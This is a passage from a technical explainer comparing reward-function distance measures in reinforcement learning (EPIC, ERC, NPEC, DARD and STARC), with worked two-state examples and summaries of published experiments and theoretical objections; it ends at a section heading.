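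The averages over B_M are never exact, but this cannot make equivalent rewards look different as long as both rewards use the same batch. Suppose that, in the two-state example, three quarters of the pairs in B_M contain state 2. The estimated canonical forms, without the constant term, are then (−0.375, 0.625, −0.375, 0.625) for R_A and (−0.75, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25) for R_B. These differ only by a constant, so the distance is still 0. This holds for any potential Φ and any batch, because an error in the average of Φ shifts all the canonical rewards equally. Sampling error in B_M can change the distance between rewards that are not equivalent, such as R_A and R_C, whose distance rises from 0.53 to 0.63 with this batch.

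Applying EPIC requires choosing where the samples come from and how many to take. In experiments, Gleave and colleagues usually recorded the transitions for D from a policy acting in the environment, then drew states for D_S and actions for D_A independently from the same recordings. They used 32,768 samples in each batch, which requires about a billion reward evaluations because the estimator combines every transition in B_V with every pair in B_M. Over 25 comparisons in a simple control task, repeated with 30 random seeds, the widest 95% confidence interval was 0.006. With 4,096 samples per batch and three seeds, it was 0.023, which is still narrow enough to distinguish most of the rewards in these experiments. They recommend adding samples until the confidence interval is narrow enough for the purpose.

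### Two alternatives that fail

There was no established distance to test EPIC against, so Gleave and colleagues built two baselines. Both start from reasonable ideas.

Episode Return Correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two reward functions assign to the same set of trajectories. Researchers had already been plotting the returns of a learned reward against those of the true one, and ERC reduces such a plot to one number. It takes little compute, and it compares returns, which are what an agent maximizes.

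However, ERC has no stage that removes shaping. Over an infinite trajectory, shaping lowers the return by Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. If every trajectory starts in the same state, this shift is constant and doesn't affect the correlation, but if the starting state varies, shaping can change the ERC distance.

Suppose the agent in the two-state example starts in either state with equal probability and moves at random. The return under R_A has a variance of 1/3 and doesn't depend on the starting state. The return under R_B is the same, minus 2 whenever the agent starts in state 2, which adds 1 to the variance. The correlation is (1/3)/√(1/3 × 4/3) = 0.5, so ERC puts these two equivalent rewards at a distance of 0.5. ERC can also put opposite rewards close together. If we shape both R_A and −R_A with a potential of 10 in state 2, most of the variation in both returns comes from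 the starting state, and their ERC distance falls to 0.11. A larger potential would bring it as close to zero as we like.

In tasks that end, shaping also adds the potential of the final state to the return, so shaping leaves the ERC distance unchanged only if the initial and final states are both fixed.

Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) deals with shaping and scale by searching for the best match. It considers every reward that differs from R₁ only by scaling and shaping and finds how close any of them comes to R₂. Only R₁ may vary, because the minimum over variants of both rewards is always zero. The result still grows with the scale of R₂, so NPEC divides it by the distance from R₂ to the nearest pure shaping term:

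D_NPEC(R₁, R₂) = min L(R, R₂) / min L(F, R₂)

Here L is an Lp distance such as L1 or L2, R ranges over the variants of R₁, and F ranges over all functions of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s). Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, which the search can approach but might not reach. If the denominator is zero, the distance is defined to be zero. In theory, NPEC lies between 0 and 1 and is zero for equivalent rewards.

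It has two faults. The first is that it is not symmetric, which Gleave and colleagues prove with a two-state world where the coverage distribution contains only transitions from a state to itself. Without discounting, shaping adds Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 to these transitions, so only the scale can be adjusted. Suppose one reward function gives 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another gives 1 in both. Halving (0, 2) gives (0, 1), which differs from (1, 1) by 0.5 on average, and no other scale gives a smaller difference. In the other direction, every multiple of (1, 1) differs from (0, 2) by at least 1 on average. Both denominators are 1, so the distance is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

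The search causes more trouble in practice. Outside small environments, Gleave and colleagues had to train a neural network to represent the best potential, and training didn't reliably converge unless they first set the scale and constant shift close to their best values. An imperfect search overestimates a minimum, and NPEC divides one overestimate by another, so the result can be too high or too low. In simulated running tasks, the estimates often exceeded 1, the largest value the definition allows.

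### Tests on hand-designed rewards

Gleave and colleagues first tried EPIC on the grid of nine cells that contains the Path and Cliff rewards. Moves were deterministic, and the coverage distribution included every action in every cell equally often. The Sparse and Dense rewards have different values on every transition but are equivalent, so their EPIC distance is 0. The distance between Path and Cliff is 0.27, not much less than the 0.37 between Sparse and Cliff.

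Training a policy on each reward would not distinguish Path from Cliff on this grid. EPIC does, because it compares the rewards for all moves in the coverage distribution, including moves that a good policy avoids. Gleave and colleagues justify the result by the different policies that the two rewards produce on a slippery floor, but the calculation involved no slipping. The distance of 0.27 does not measure how much an agent would lose on a slippery floor, because that loss also depends on how often the agent slips.

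NPEC gave similar results on the grid but separated the rewards less clearly. Its distances from another reward, Penalty, to the rest were all between 0.98 and 1, while EPIC's ranged from 0.66 to 1.

In PointMass, an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach a goal. The sparse reward is 1 within 0.05 of the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the dense reward adds shaping based on the agent's position. Both rewards have versions with and without a penalty for strong acceleration. Gleave and colleagues estimated the distances from trajectories of an agent acting at random. The EPIC distance between equivalent sparse and dense rewards was less than 0.001. For one such pair, the NPEC distance was 0.58 and the ERC distance was 0.56.

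The correct value is 0. NPEC's exact value for equivalent rewards is also 0, so all of its 0.58 is search error, which better optimization could in principle reduce. ERC's 0.56 comes from the random starting states in PointMass, by the same mechanism that gave 0.5 in the two-state example. More data would not help, since ERC's confidence intervals in this task were already narrower than 0.02.

ERC did better than EPIC in one respect. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the rewards were for either running or backflips, each forwards or backwards. EPIC gave about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards, for every pair of a running reward and a backflip reward. ERC gave lower distances when both rewards were for the same direction, because moving in that direction raises the return under both, even if the rewards are hardly correlated on single transitions. Gleave and colleagues conclude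 that ERC can be attractive in some circumstances but warn against using it alone because shaping is likely to distort its distances.

### Comparing with a proxy

Since EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, a benchmark's builders can replace an expensive true reward R with a proxy R_P. If the proxy is within ε of R, any learned reward R̂ satisfies

D_EPIC(R̂, R) ≤ D_EPIC(R̂, R_P) + ε

The inequality also works in the other direction, so the distance from R̂ to the true reward is at least D_EPIC(R̂, R_P) − ε. This limits how finely such a benchmark can rank learned rewards. With ε = 0.05, a learned reward at 0.10 from the proxy is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the true reward, and one at 0.18 is between 0.13 and 0.23. The ranges overlap, so the first may not be the better one. The order is certain only if the distances from the proxy differ by more than 2ε, here 0.10.

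All the distances must use the same D, D_S and D_A, since the triangle inequality doesn't apply to distances computed over different transitions. Whoever builds the proxy must therefore publish their samples, or a way to produce them, along with it. A proxy is unnecessary where the true reward is easy to obtain. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which models estimate at each step how close an agent is to a goal described in text. The true progress scores are available for every trajectory, so the benchmark computes the EPIC distance to them directly and averages it over the trajectories.

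## What goes wrong on impossible transitions, and does DARD fix it?

EPIC removes shaping by averaging over pairs of states that it draws independently. Most of the resulting transitions can't happen. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10 by 10 grid where the agent moves one cell at a time. With four moves there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but only 400 of them are possible if every move has a single outcome. If EPIC draws states and actions uniformly, 99% of the transitions in its averages are therefore impossible.

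This does little harm if a person wrote the reward function and it has sensible values everywhere. But a neural network outputs a reward for any transition, including ones unlike anything in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Such a transition can't appear in data collected from a real robot, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrarily wrong.

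In the two-state example, one such error distorts the EPIC distance. Suppose a learned reward R_N agrees with R_A everywhere except on one impossible transition, choosing to stay in state 1 but arriving in state 2, where it gives 5 instead of 1. No agent can collect this reward, so every policy has the same return under R_N as under R_A. But the error raises m(1), the mean reward for transitions from state 1, from 0.5 to 1.5. Apart from a constant, the canonical rewards for the four possible moves are then (−0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.75), compared with (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) for R_A. The EPIC distance between R_N and R_A over these moves is 0.53, the same as between R_A and R_C, which reward different behaviour. If the wrong reward were 9 instead of 5, the distance would be 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards.

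Impossible transitions enter this calculation through the averages in the canonical form, which are taken before the correlation. Gleave and colleagues advise against coverage distributions that put probability on teleporting. But a realistic coverage distribution doesn't solve the problem, since the correlation here already used only possible moves.

### Why EPIC includes them

Gleave and colleagues included impossible transitions on purpose, because some may become possible after deployment. For example, sliding into the stairwell becomes possible when the nine-cell floor gets wet. Wulfe and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that if nothing is known about the dynamics, one could justifiably treat two rewards as different even if they disagree only on impossible transitions.

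The value of this protection depends on which changes are likely. A floor may become wet and someone may move a wall, but a robot arm will not jump from one pose to another. EPIC's averages don't distinguish between these cases, so for a learned reward, much of the distance can come from errors that no realistic change of environment would expose. DARD is meant for settings where the dynamics will stay roughly the same, which Wulfe and colleagues consider common in physical systems.

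### How DARD uses the dynamics

DARD replaces EPIC's canonical form with

C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

A is a random action, as in EPIC. In DARD, S' is a state that the agent could reach from s in one move, and S'' is a state it could reach from s' in one move. Both come from a transition model T, which can be a simulator or a neural network that predicts the next state. DARD then takes the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution, as EPIC does.

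If someone shapes R with a potential Φ, each term changes as follows, with averages taken over the random states.

| Term | Change due to shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
| γR(s', A, S'') | γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(s') |
| −R(s, A, S') | Φ(s) − γΦ(S') |
| −γR(S', A, S'') | γΦ(S') − γ²Φ(S'') |

The four changes add up to zero whatever T is, so shaping has no effect on the result. Two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale therefore have a distance of zero, even if the transition model is badly wrong.

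The table also shows why DARD cannot avoid all impossible transitions. The first three changes leave γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'), and cancelling this requires the reward for a transition from S' to S''. The agent could move from s' to S'', but it may not be able to move there from S'. Suppose the robot on the nine-cell floor moves from the start to the centre. S' could be the top left corner, which is one move from the start, and S'' could be the goal, which is one move from the centre. The last term then includes a jump from the corner to the goal, which are three moves apart. On any grid where the agent moves one cell at a time, S' and S'' are at most three moves apart, however large the grid, whereas EPIC's averages include jumps between any two cells.

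In the two-state example, a random action leads to either state with equal probability, and DARD gives R_A, R_B and R_C the same canonical forms as EPIC does. For R_N, however, DARD leaves the wrong reward of 5 out of the averages over possible moves, and the 5 enters only the last term, when s' is state 2. R_N's canonical rewards for the four possible moves are (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 0). These have half the spread of R_A's canonical rewards but correlate with them perfectly, so the DARD distance between R_N and R_A is 0. This calculation follows Wulfe and colleagues' implementation, which draws the action that leads to S' separately from A.

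### Tests on learned rewards

Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while other balls bounce around it. When EPIC pairs two states at random, all the balls jump to new positions at once. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds, from collecting data to training a policy on each reward and measuring the policy's return under the true reward.

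Two of the rewards were hand-made variants of the true reward. The shaped reward adds a potential based on the distance to the goal. The feasibility reward equals the shaped reward on possible transitions and is random noise on all others. Two more were neural networks. One was fitted by regression directly to the shaped reward, and the other was trained on preferences between trajectory segments, based on their true returns. The distances below are from the true reward, over transitions from an agent that acts at random.

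| Environment | Reward | Return | EPIC | DARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | Shaped | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Feasibility | 12.2 | 0.642 | 0 |
| | Regression | 12.0 | 0.690 | 0.028 |
| | Preferences | 10.8 | 0.697 | 0.110 |
| Reacher | Shaped | 78.4 | 0 | 0 |
| | Feasibility | 83.4 | 0.529 | 0 |
| | Regression | 82.3 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| | Preferences | 32.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC places the regression model at a distance of 0.690 from the true reward, almost as far as an unrelated reward, although a policy trained on the model does as well as one trained on the shaped reward. DARD gives a distance of 0.028. The gap is this large partly because the network's inputs included squared distances between the two states, which Wulfe and colleagues chose to make the network produce errors on impossible transitions. In Reacher, the network received the plain state, action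 and next state, and EPIC's distance was 0.182.

The preference model in Reacher is a more serious case because it trained much worse policies, with a return of 32.8 against 82.3 for the regression model. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward is slightly smaller, at 0.165 against 0.182. With five seeds, the standard errors of these distances are 0.004 and 0.011, so EPIC's order could easily be chance, and it is safer to conclude that EPIC failed to separate the two models. DARD ranks them correctly, at 0.064 against 0.050, and the difference is nearly five times its standard error.

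Even so, DARD distances poorly predict how much return is lost. The difference of 0.014 between the regression and preference models accompanies a 60% loss of return. In Bouncing Balls, the preference model's DARD distance is larger, at 0.110, yet its policies earned only a tenth less return than the regression model's. The distances also vary with coverage. On transitions from an expert policy in Reacher, the regression model's DARD distance rises to 0.184, slightly above its EPIC distance of 0.175, though DARD still ranks it ahead of the preference model.

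To check that impossible transitions were the cause, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model, called REGRESS OOD (for "out of distribution"). They combined each starting state with actions and next states from elsewhere in the data, so the network learned the right rewards for the kind of transitions that EPIC samples. Policies trained on this model were about as good as those trained on the ordinary regression model, but its EPIC distance was only 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher. This is strong evidence that the earlier EPIC distances came from errors on impossible transitions. The method is impractical, though, because it requires true rewards for transitions that nobody can observe, and people would find it hard to rate impossible behavior, such as a robot teleporting.

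The same control shows that DARD's last term has a drawback. In Reacher, the DARD distance was 0.031 for REGRESS OOD and 0.050 for the ordinary regression model, a gap that Wulfe and colleagues attribute to slightly impossible transitions. The feasibility reward can't reveal this drawback. Its DARD distance of 0 suggests that the last term's short jumps passed the feasibility test, since random noise on those jumps would have produced a positive distance.

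Wulfe and colleagues also generated 128 random rewards in Reacher by varying the weights on distance from the goal, effort and reaching the goal. Policies trained on rewards with small DARD distances were generally better. However, both the DARD distance and the return depended heavily on whether the reward for reaching the goal was positive or negative, so the test mostly shows that DARD can detect a reversed goal.

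### When the transition model is wrong

The results above used a simulator for Reacher and a constant-velocity model for Bouncing Balls. Wulfe and colleagues repeated the comparisons with neural networks that had learned the dynamics from data. Most distances barely changed; for example, the distance for the regression model in Bouncing Balls went from 0.028 to 0.029. DARD needs only one-step predictions, so errors do not build up as they do when a model predicts a whole trajectory.

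The exception was Reacher with expert transitions, where the regression model's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The expert keeps the arm's tip close to the target, so a small error in the predicted position can change whether the tip counts as having reached it. The learned model tended to predict movements that were too large, which put the tip clearly outside the target area, where the reward was easier to predict. This made the learned reward look better than it was.

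A worse case is a transition model that leaves out rare events. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a driving model that never predicts a collision because its training data contain so few. DARD might then find no difference between two rewards that differ only on collisions. It would still detect the difference if the coverage distribution contained collisions, because the first term of the formula is the reward of the recorded transition. The model can also create false differences by predicting impossible next states on which two otherwise equivalent rewards differ.

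### When nearby rewards are almost equal

DARD compares each reward with the rewards of nearby transitions. If these are all nearly the same, the differences may be mostly noise.

The calculation is simple when the reward depends only on the next state, R = r(s'). The two terms that contain S'' then cancel, and the transformed reward is

r(s') − E[r(S')]

This is the reward of the state the agent reached, minus the average reward of the states it could have reached from s. Suppose r is minus the distance to a goal in metres, and a robot moves at most 1 centimetre per step. All the states it can reach in one step are within 2 centimetres of each other, so the transformed reward is never larger than 0.02. A neural network with errors of 0.02 would fit r very well over a room several metres wide, but after DARD's transformation the errors are as large as the signal. The Pearson correlation then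 rescales both rewards, which doesn't reduce the noise relative to the signal. EPIC instead subtracts an average over the whole room, so it keeps the large differences in reward between states near the goal and states far from it.

Wulfe and colleagues found this failure in Point Maze, the maze where Gleave and colleagues had tested EPIC on learned rewards. With transitions from random actions, a regression model was at a DARD distance of 0.195 from the true reward, while its EPIC distance was 0.015. On expert transitions the distances were 0.480 and 0.034. The researchers then made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring transitions had more distinct rewards. DARD's distances fell to 0.016 and 0.048, much closer to EPIC's. (Policies trained on the learned reward did do worse than policies trained on the true one in the original maze, with a return of −8.02 against −4.73, so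 part of the DARD distance may be genuine.)

EPIC's small distances in the maze are weak evidence of how it handles impossible transitions in general. The true reward in the maze depends only on the current state and the action. Wulfe and colleagues point out that a network trained on this reward tends to ignore the next state, so pairing states at random hardly affects its output.

"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" recommends using DARD only where at least some neighbouring transitions have clearly different rewards. For this reason, its Reacher experiment adds a reward for reaching the goal and lengthens the interval between states from 2 simulator steps to 5. Many robots run with short time steps and smooth rewards, so this restriction excludes many of the physical systems that DARD would otherwise suit.

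### Objections from theory

Skalse and colleagues, who designed STARC as another way to take the dynamics into account, object that impossible transitions can still influence DARD. They prove it with a world of three states and two actions, where γ is 0.9. Both actions lead from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. Two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, give 0 for every possible transition. For impossible transitions, R₁ gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and R₂ does the reverse. Every policy returns 0 under both, so they rank policies the same way and regret is always zero.

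If (s, a, s') is possible, all the terms in its DARD transformation are zero. If it is impossible, the two middle terms are still zero because they use only possible transitions, but the last term uses the jump from S' to S'', which is also impossible. The average reward for that jump over the two actions is 0.5, so the last term subtracts 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. For impossible transitions, the transformed R₁ is 0.55 for the first action and −0.45 for the second, and the transformed R₂ has these two values swapped. If the coverage distribution gives equal weight to all 18 combinations of state, action and next state, the correlation is −0.993 and the distance is 0.998, almost the maximum.

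This result depends on the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues define DARD with s and s' drawn independently for the correlation, so two thirds of the transitions used to compute it are impossible. Wulfe and colleagues allow any coverage distribution and used transitions recorded from the environment in their experiments. In the three-state world, recorded transitions would all have a transformed reward of 0, so the distance would be undefined.

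The two-state example shows that the objection holds even when every transition in the correlation is possible. If we raise R_N's reward for the impossible transition from 5 to 13, the transformed rewards for the four possible moves become (−0.5, −1, −0.5, −1). These are higher for arriving in state 1, although R_N itself rewards arriving in state 2. The DARD distance is then 1, the maximum, between R_N and R_A, which agree on every possible move, and 0 between R_N and −R_A, which order policies in opposite ways.

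This can happen because DARD's transformation is not potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues also object to. EPIC's canonical form adds only a shaping term to the original reward. A shaping term is always the sum of a function of s' and a function of s, but DARD's last term can depend on s and s' jointly. Skalse and colleagues say it is unclear whether a reward and its DARD transformation order policies the same way. With the value of 13, R_N and its transformation order them in opposite ways. Skalse and colleagues also note that applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once, which would be odd for a standard form.

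Their remaining objection is that Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound, so two rewards might have a small DARD distance and yet unlimited regret. R_N and −R_A are at DARD distance 0, but an agent that starts in state 1 and optimizes −R_A stays there and earns 0 under R_N, while the best policy earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. So when the coverage distribution contains only possible transitions, no regret bound can hold for DARD without some limit on the rewards for impossible ones. EPIC can exaggerate the distance between equivalent rewards, as it did for R_N and R_A, but it can't put opposite rewards at distance 0 if the coverage distribution includes every possible transition.

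The example is extreme because half of the jumps in its last term are impossible and the error is twelve times as large as any true reward. In an environment with many states and short steps, the jumps are close to real transitions, so a network's errors on them are probably smaller, as the modest effect in Reacher suggests. But this depends on the particular network, and a user of DARD would have to check it for each new reward.

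Wulfe and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to these objections, and there seems to be no later regret bound for DARD. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove a regret bound for SRRD. They also show that DARD and EPIC have the same canonical form when every state can follow every other state under every action and the averages use the same distributions. EPIC's regret bound then applies to DARD too, but DARD has no impossible transitions to avoid in that case.

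## How do STARC metrics build the environment into the distance?

In *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances*, Jenner, Skalse and Gleave (2022) criticized EPIC and DARD as ad hoc. They objected that both distances ignore only some of the harmless changes to a reward and have serious pathologies in some settings. Their workshop paper defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. Gleave had led the work on EPIC, and all three also worked on STARC, which appeared a year after the workshop paper. STARC is a method for constructing distances that leaves several choices open, and any distance built this way ignores S'-redistribution as well as shaping and scale.

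### Three steps

A STARC metric compares two reward functions as follows.

1. A canonicalization c turns each reward function R into c(R).
2. Dividing c(R) by its size n(c(R)) gives a standardized reward s(R). If c(R) is zero everywhere, it stays as it is.
3. The distance is m(s(R₁), s(R₂)), where m is a metric.

The canonicalization c must be linear, c(R) may differ from R only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and c(R₁) and c(R₂) must be equal exactly when R₁ and R₂ differ only in those two ways. Because c is linear, c(100R) equals 100c(R), and the division in step 2 removes the factor of 100. The other two requirements imply that applying c twice gives the same result as applying it once, which DARD's transformation does not guarantee. EPIC's canonical form meets the same requirements with potential shaping as the only allowed difference, so EPIC follows the three steps but is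 not a STARC metric.

The size n can be any norm on the canonical rewards, such as L1 (the sum of the absolute values), L2 or L∞ (the largest absolute value). The metric m can be the distance given by any norm, or any metric that stays within fixed positive factors of a norm, such as the angle between two rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the L2 norm for n and half the L2 distance for m, so the result runs from 0 to 1. With this choice, a reward under which all policies earn the same is at distance 0.5 from every reward under which they don't.

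Skalse and colleagues compare the first two steps, canonicalization and division, to setting the zero point and unit of a utility scale. If a person chooses between lotteries by expected utility, adding a constant to all utilities or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change their choices. We can therefore set the utility of one option to zero and the overall size to one, and any two utility functions that still differ must rank some pair of lotteries differently. The comparison isn't exact, because policies cannot produce every possible lottery over trajectories.

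### Value-Adjusted Levelling

*STARC*'s most practical canonicalization is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

S' is a random next state drawn from the transition dynamics, and V^π is the value function of a policy π under R. The user may pick any π but must use the same one for every reward. The output doesn't depend on s', because the formula averages over the possible next states.

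The terms γV^π(S') − V^π(s) are potential shaping with V^π as the potential, and replacing a reward by its average over S' is S'-redistribution. So c(R) differs from R only by these two permitted transformations. c(R) is also linear in R, because V^π is a weighted sum of rewards and the weights depend only on π and the dynamics.

To show that shaping has no effect on c(R), let R₂ be R₁ shaped with a potential Φ. Shaping lowers the value of every state by its potential, so V₂ = V₁ − Φ, where V₁ and V₂ are the values of π under the two rewards. Substituting this into the formula gives

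c(R₂)(s, a, s') = E[R₁(s, a, S') + γΦ(S') − Φ(s) − (V₁(s) − Φ(s)) + γ(V₁(S') − Φ(S'))]

The Φ(s) terms cancel, as do the Φ(S') terms, leaving c(R₁). S'-redistribution has no effect either, because the formula, including V^π, depends on R only through the expected reward of each action. Conversely, if c(R₁) = c(R₂), shaping and S'-redistribution alone can turn R₁ into c(R₁) and then into R₂.

VAL gives the advantage of action a under π, which is how much better a is than what π does on average. The term E[R(s, a, S') + γV^π(S')] is the expected return of taking a in state s and then following π, and subtracting V^π(s) from it gives the advantage.

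### VAL in the two-state world

Let π be the uniform policy, which stays or goes with equal probability. Under R_A it earns an average of 0.5 per move from either state, and with γ = 0.5 this adds up to a value of 1. The other values are calculated the same way.

| | R_A | R_B | R_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of state 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value of state 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |

R_B is R_A shaped with a potential of 2 in state 2, and its value there is lower by exactly 2. For the move from 1 to 2, VAL gives 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 under R_A and 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under R_B. Under R_C the same move gets 1 − 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.375. All the canonical rewards for the four possible moves are

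- c(R_A) = c(R_B) = (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5)
- c(R_C) = (−0.375, 0.375, 0.125, −0.125).

These are EPIC's canonical forms. After we divide each by its L2 size, the L2 distance between R_A and R_C is 1.05, twice their EPIC distance of 0.53. Half the L2 distance therefore equals the EPIC distance, and the rest of this section uses half the L2 distance unless noted otherwise.

The match depends on how this world's transitions work. EPIC subtracts m(s), the mean reward for leaving s by a random action to a random state, while VAL subtracts the value V^π(s), which also counts the rewards of all later moves. In the two-state world, a random action is equally likely to lead to either state, wherever the agent is. The later moves are therefore worth the same from both states, so V^π and m differ only by a constant, and the canonical forms are identical, including their constant terms. On the nine-cell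 floor, a random move from a corner reaches only the neighbouring cells, so V^π and m differ by more than a constant and the two methods give different canonical forms.

Two more conditions have to hold, one of which is that the reward has sensible values on impossible transitions. The learned reward R_N violates this condition, and its error on an impossible transition distorted both EPIC and DARD. VAL doesn't use the reward on that transition, so R_N is at distance 0 from R_A and 1 from −R_A, however large the error.

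The remaining condition is that every action has a single outcome. Suppose the agent gets a third action, toss, which leads from either state to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. R_A still gives 1 for arriving in state 2 and 0 for arriving in state 1. R_D gives the same rewards as R_A for staying and going, but 10 for a toss that lands in state 1 and −9 for one that lands in state 2. The expected reward of a toss is 0.5 under both, so R_A and R_D order all policies the same way.

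VAL maps R_A and R_D to the same canonical reward, which is −0.5 for moving to state 1, 0.5 for moving to state 2 and 0 for a toss, so the STARC distance between them is 0. EPIC gives each outcome of a toss its own canonical reward. The rewards for the two outcomes are −0.5 and 0.5 under R_A, but 9.5 and −9.5 under R_D. With uniform distributions throughout, the correlation is −0.52 and the EPIC distance is 0.87, which is larger than the distance between uncorrelated rewards.

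### Rewards as directions

The recipe can be interpreted geometrically using the discounted visit counts from the proof about policy orderings. A policy's *occupancy measure* lists these counts for every transition. Expected return is linear in these counts, although it is nonlinear in the policy itself, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out.

In the original two-state world, without the toss, suppose the agent starts in either state with equal probability. The policies that always take the same action in a given state have these occupancy measures:

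| Policy | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 2 | Return, R_A | Return, R_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to state 2 and stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Go to state 1 and stay | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is a point in four-dimensional space, but all four points lie in one plane, where they are the corners of a quadrilateral. Every other policy, including random ones, corresponds to a point inside the quadrilateral or on its edge. In general, the occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this polytope by linear constraints.

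These constraints explain its dimension. Once we know how often a policy takes each action in each state, the dynamics determine how often each next state follows, so |S||A| numbers are enough for |S| states and |A| actions. For every state, the discounted number of visits must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the discounted number of transitions into it. This gives one equation per state, so |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions remain. In the two-state world that is 2 × 1 = 2, the dimension of the plane.

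Counting the harmless changes gives the same answer. A reward function assigns a number to each of the |S||A||S| transitions. Only the expected reward of each action in each state matters, which leaves |S||A| numbers, and shaping can adjust one potential per state, which removes another |S|. In the two-state world, this reduces eight numbers to four and then to two. Those two numbers define a vector in a plane, and scaling removes its length, so every reward function that distinguishes between policies in this world reduces to a direction in that plane.

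Within the polytope, expected return rises fastest in that direction. The part of a reward function perpendicular to the polytope adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't affect the ordering. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that two rewards order the policies the same way exactly when the angle between their projections is zero. For R_A and R_C the angle is about 66°.

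### The smallest equivalent reward

Projecting a reward in this way is a canonicalization. It is also *minimal* for the L2 norm, which means that c(R) has the smallest L2 norm of all the rewards that differ from R by shaping and S'-redistribution. These changes form a subspace, so we can split R into a part X perpendicular to the subspace and a part Y inside it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared norm of R is the squared norm of X plus that of Y. Shaping and redistribution change only Y, so the norm is smallest when Y is zero, which leaves X, the projection c(R).

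X is also the projection onto the directions of the polytope. A reward is perpendicular to all these directions exactly when every policy has the same expected return under it. These are the rewards we can get from the zero reward by shaping and redistribution.

For the four possible moves, the minimal canonical forms are (−0.6, 0.2, −0.2, 0.6) for R_A and R_B, and (−0.4, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1) for R_C. The form for R_A and R_B has a squared size of 0.8, compared with 1 for VAL's version. The distance between R_A and R_C is 0.54.

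Skalse and colleagues prove that exactly one minimal canonicalization exists for L2 and for any weighted version of it. Other norms can have several, and L∞ always does, because more than one equivalent reward has the smallest size. Minimal canonicalization is convenient in proofs, but they found it too computationally demanding for the thousands of rewards in their experiments, whereas VAL needs only a value function.

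With minimal canonicalization, half the L2 distance equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the projected rewards. A right angle gives √(1/2) ≈ 0.71, the same distance that EPIC gives for uncorrelated rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses this distance and gives its value as close to 0.5 for almost all reward functions. That figure looks too low, since random rewards in a large environment are nearly at right angles. It would be correct if the distance were the angle divided by 180°.

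### How much the free choices matter

VAL's canonical rewards are generally not parallel to the polytope, so the angle between them can differ from the true angle. With the uniform policy, VAL gives an angle of 63° between R_A and R_C, while the true angle is 66°. Another policy can distort the angle more. If π goes to state 2 and stays there, VAL gives (−1, 0, −1, 0) for R_A and (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) for R_C, and the angle between them is 90°.

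Another choice for the size n is max J − min J, the range between the highest and lowest expected return of any policy. This range is a norm on canonical rewards, because the only canonical reward that gives every policy the same expected return is zero everywhere. It is not a norm on all reward functions, because it is zero for any reward that consists only of shaping. Dividing a canonical reward by its range makes the best policy's expected return exactly 1 higher than the worst policy's, so the difference in return between any two policies is a fraction of the full range. In the two-state world, the range is 2 for R_A and 1 for R_C.

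These are the distances between R_A and R_C under five versions of the recipe, calculated over the four possible moves:

| Canonicalization | Size n | Metric m | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL, uniform policy | L1 | half L1 | 0.50 |
| VAL, uniform policy | L2 | half L2 | 0.53 |
| Minimal for L2 | L2 | half L2 | 0.54 |
| VAL, uniform policy | max J − min J | L2 | 0.56 |
| VAL, go to state 2 and stay | L2 | half L2 | 0.71 |

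All five versions put R_A and R_B at distance 0, and R_A and −R_A at distance 1. For pairs between these extremes, the versions agree only up to constant factors that depend on the environment. A STARC distance therefore means little unless you know which version produced it, and 0.5 from one version can't be compared with 0.6 from another.

### A distance for one environment

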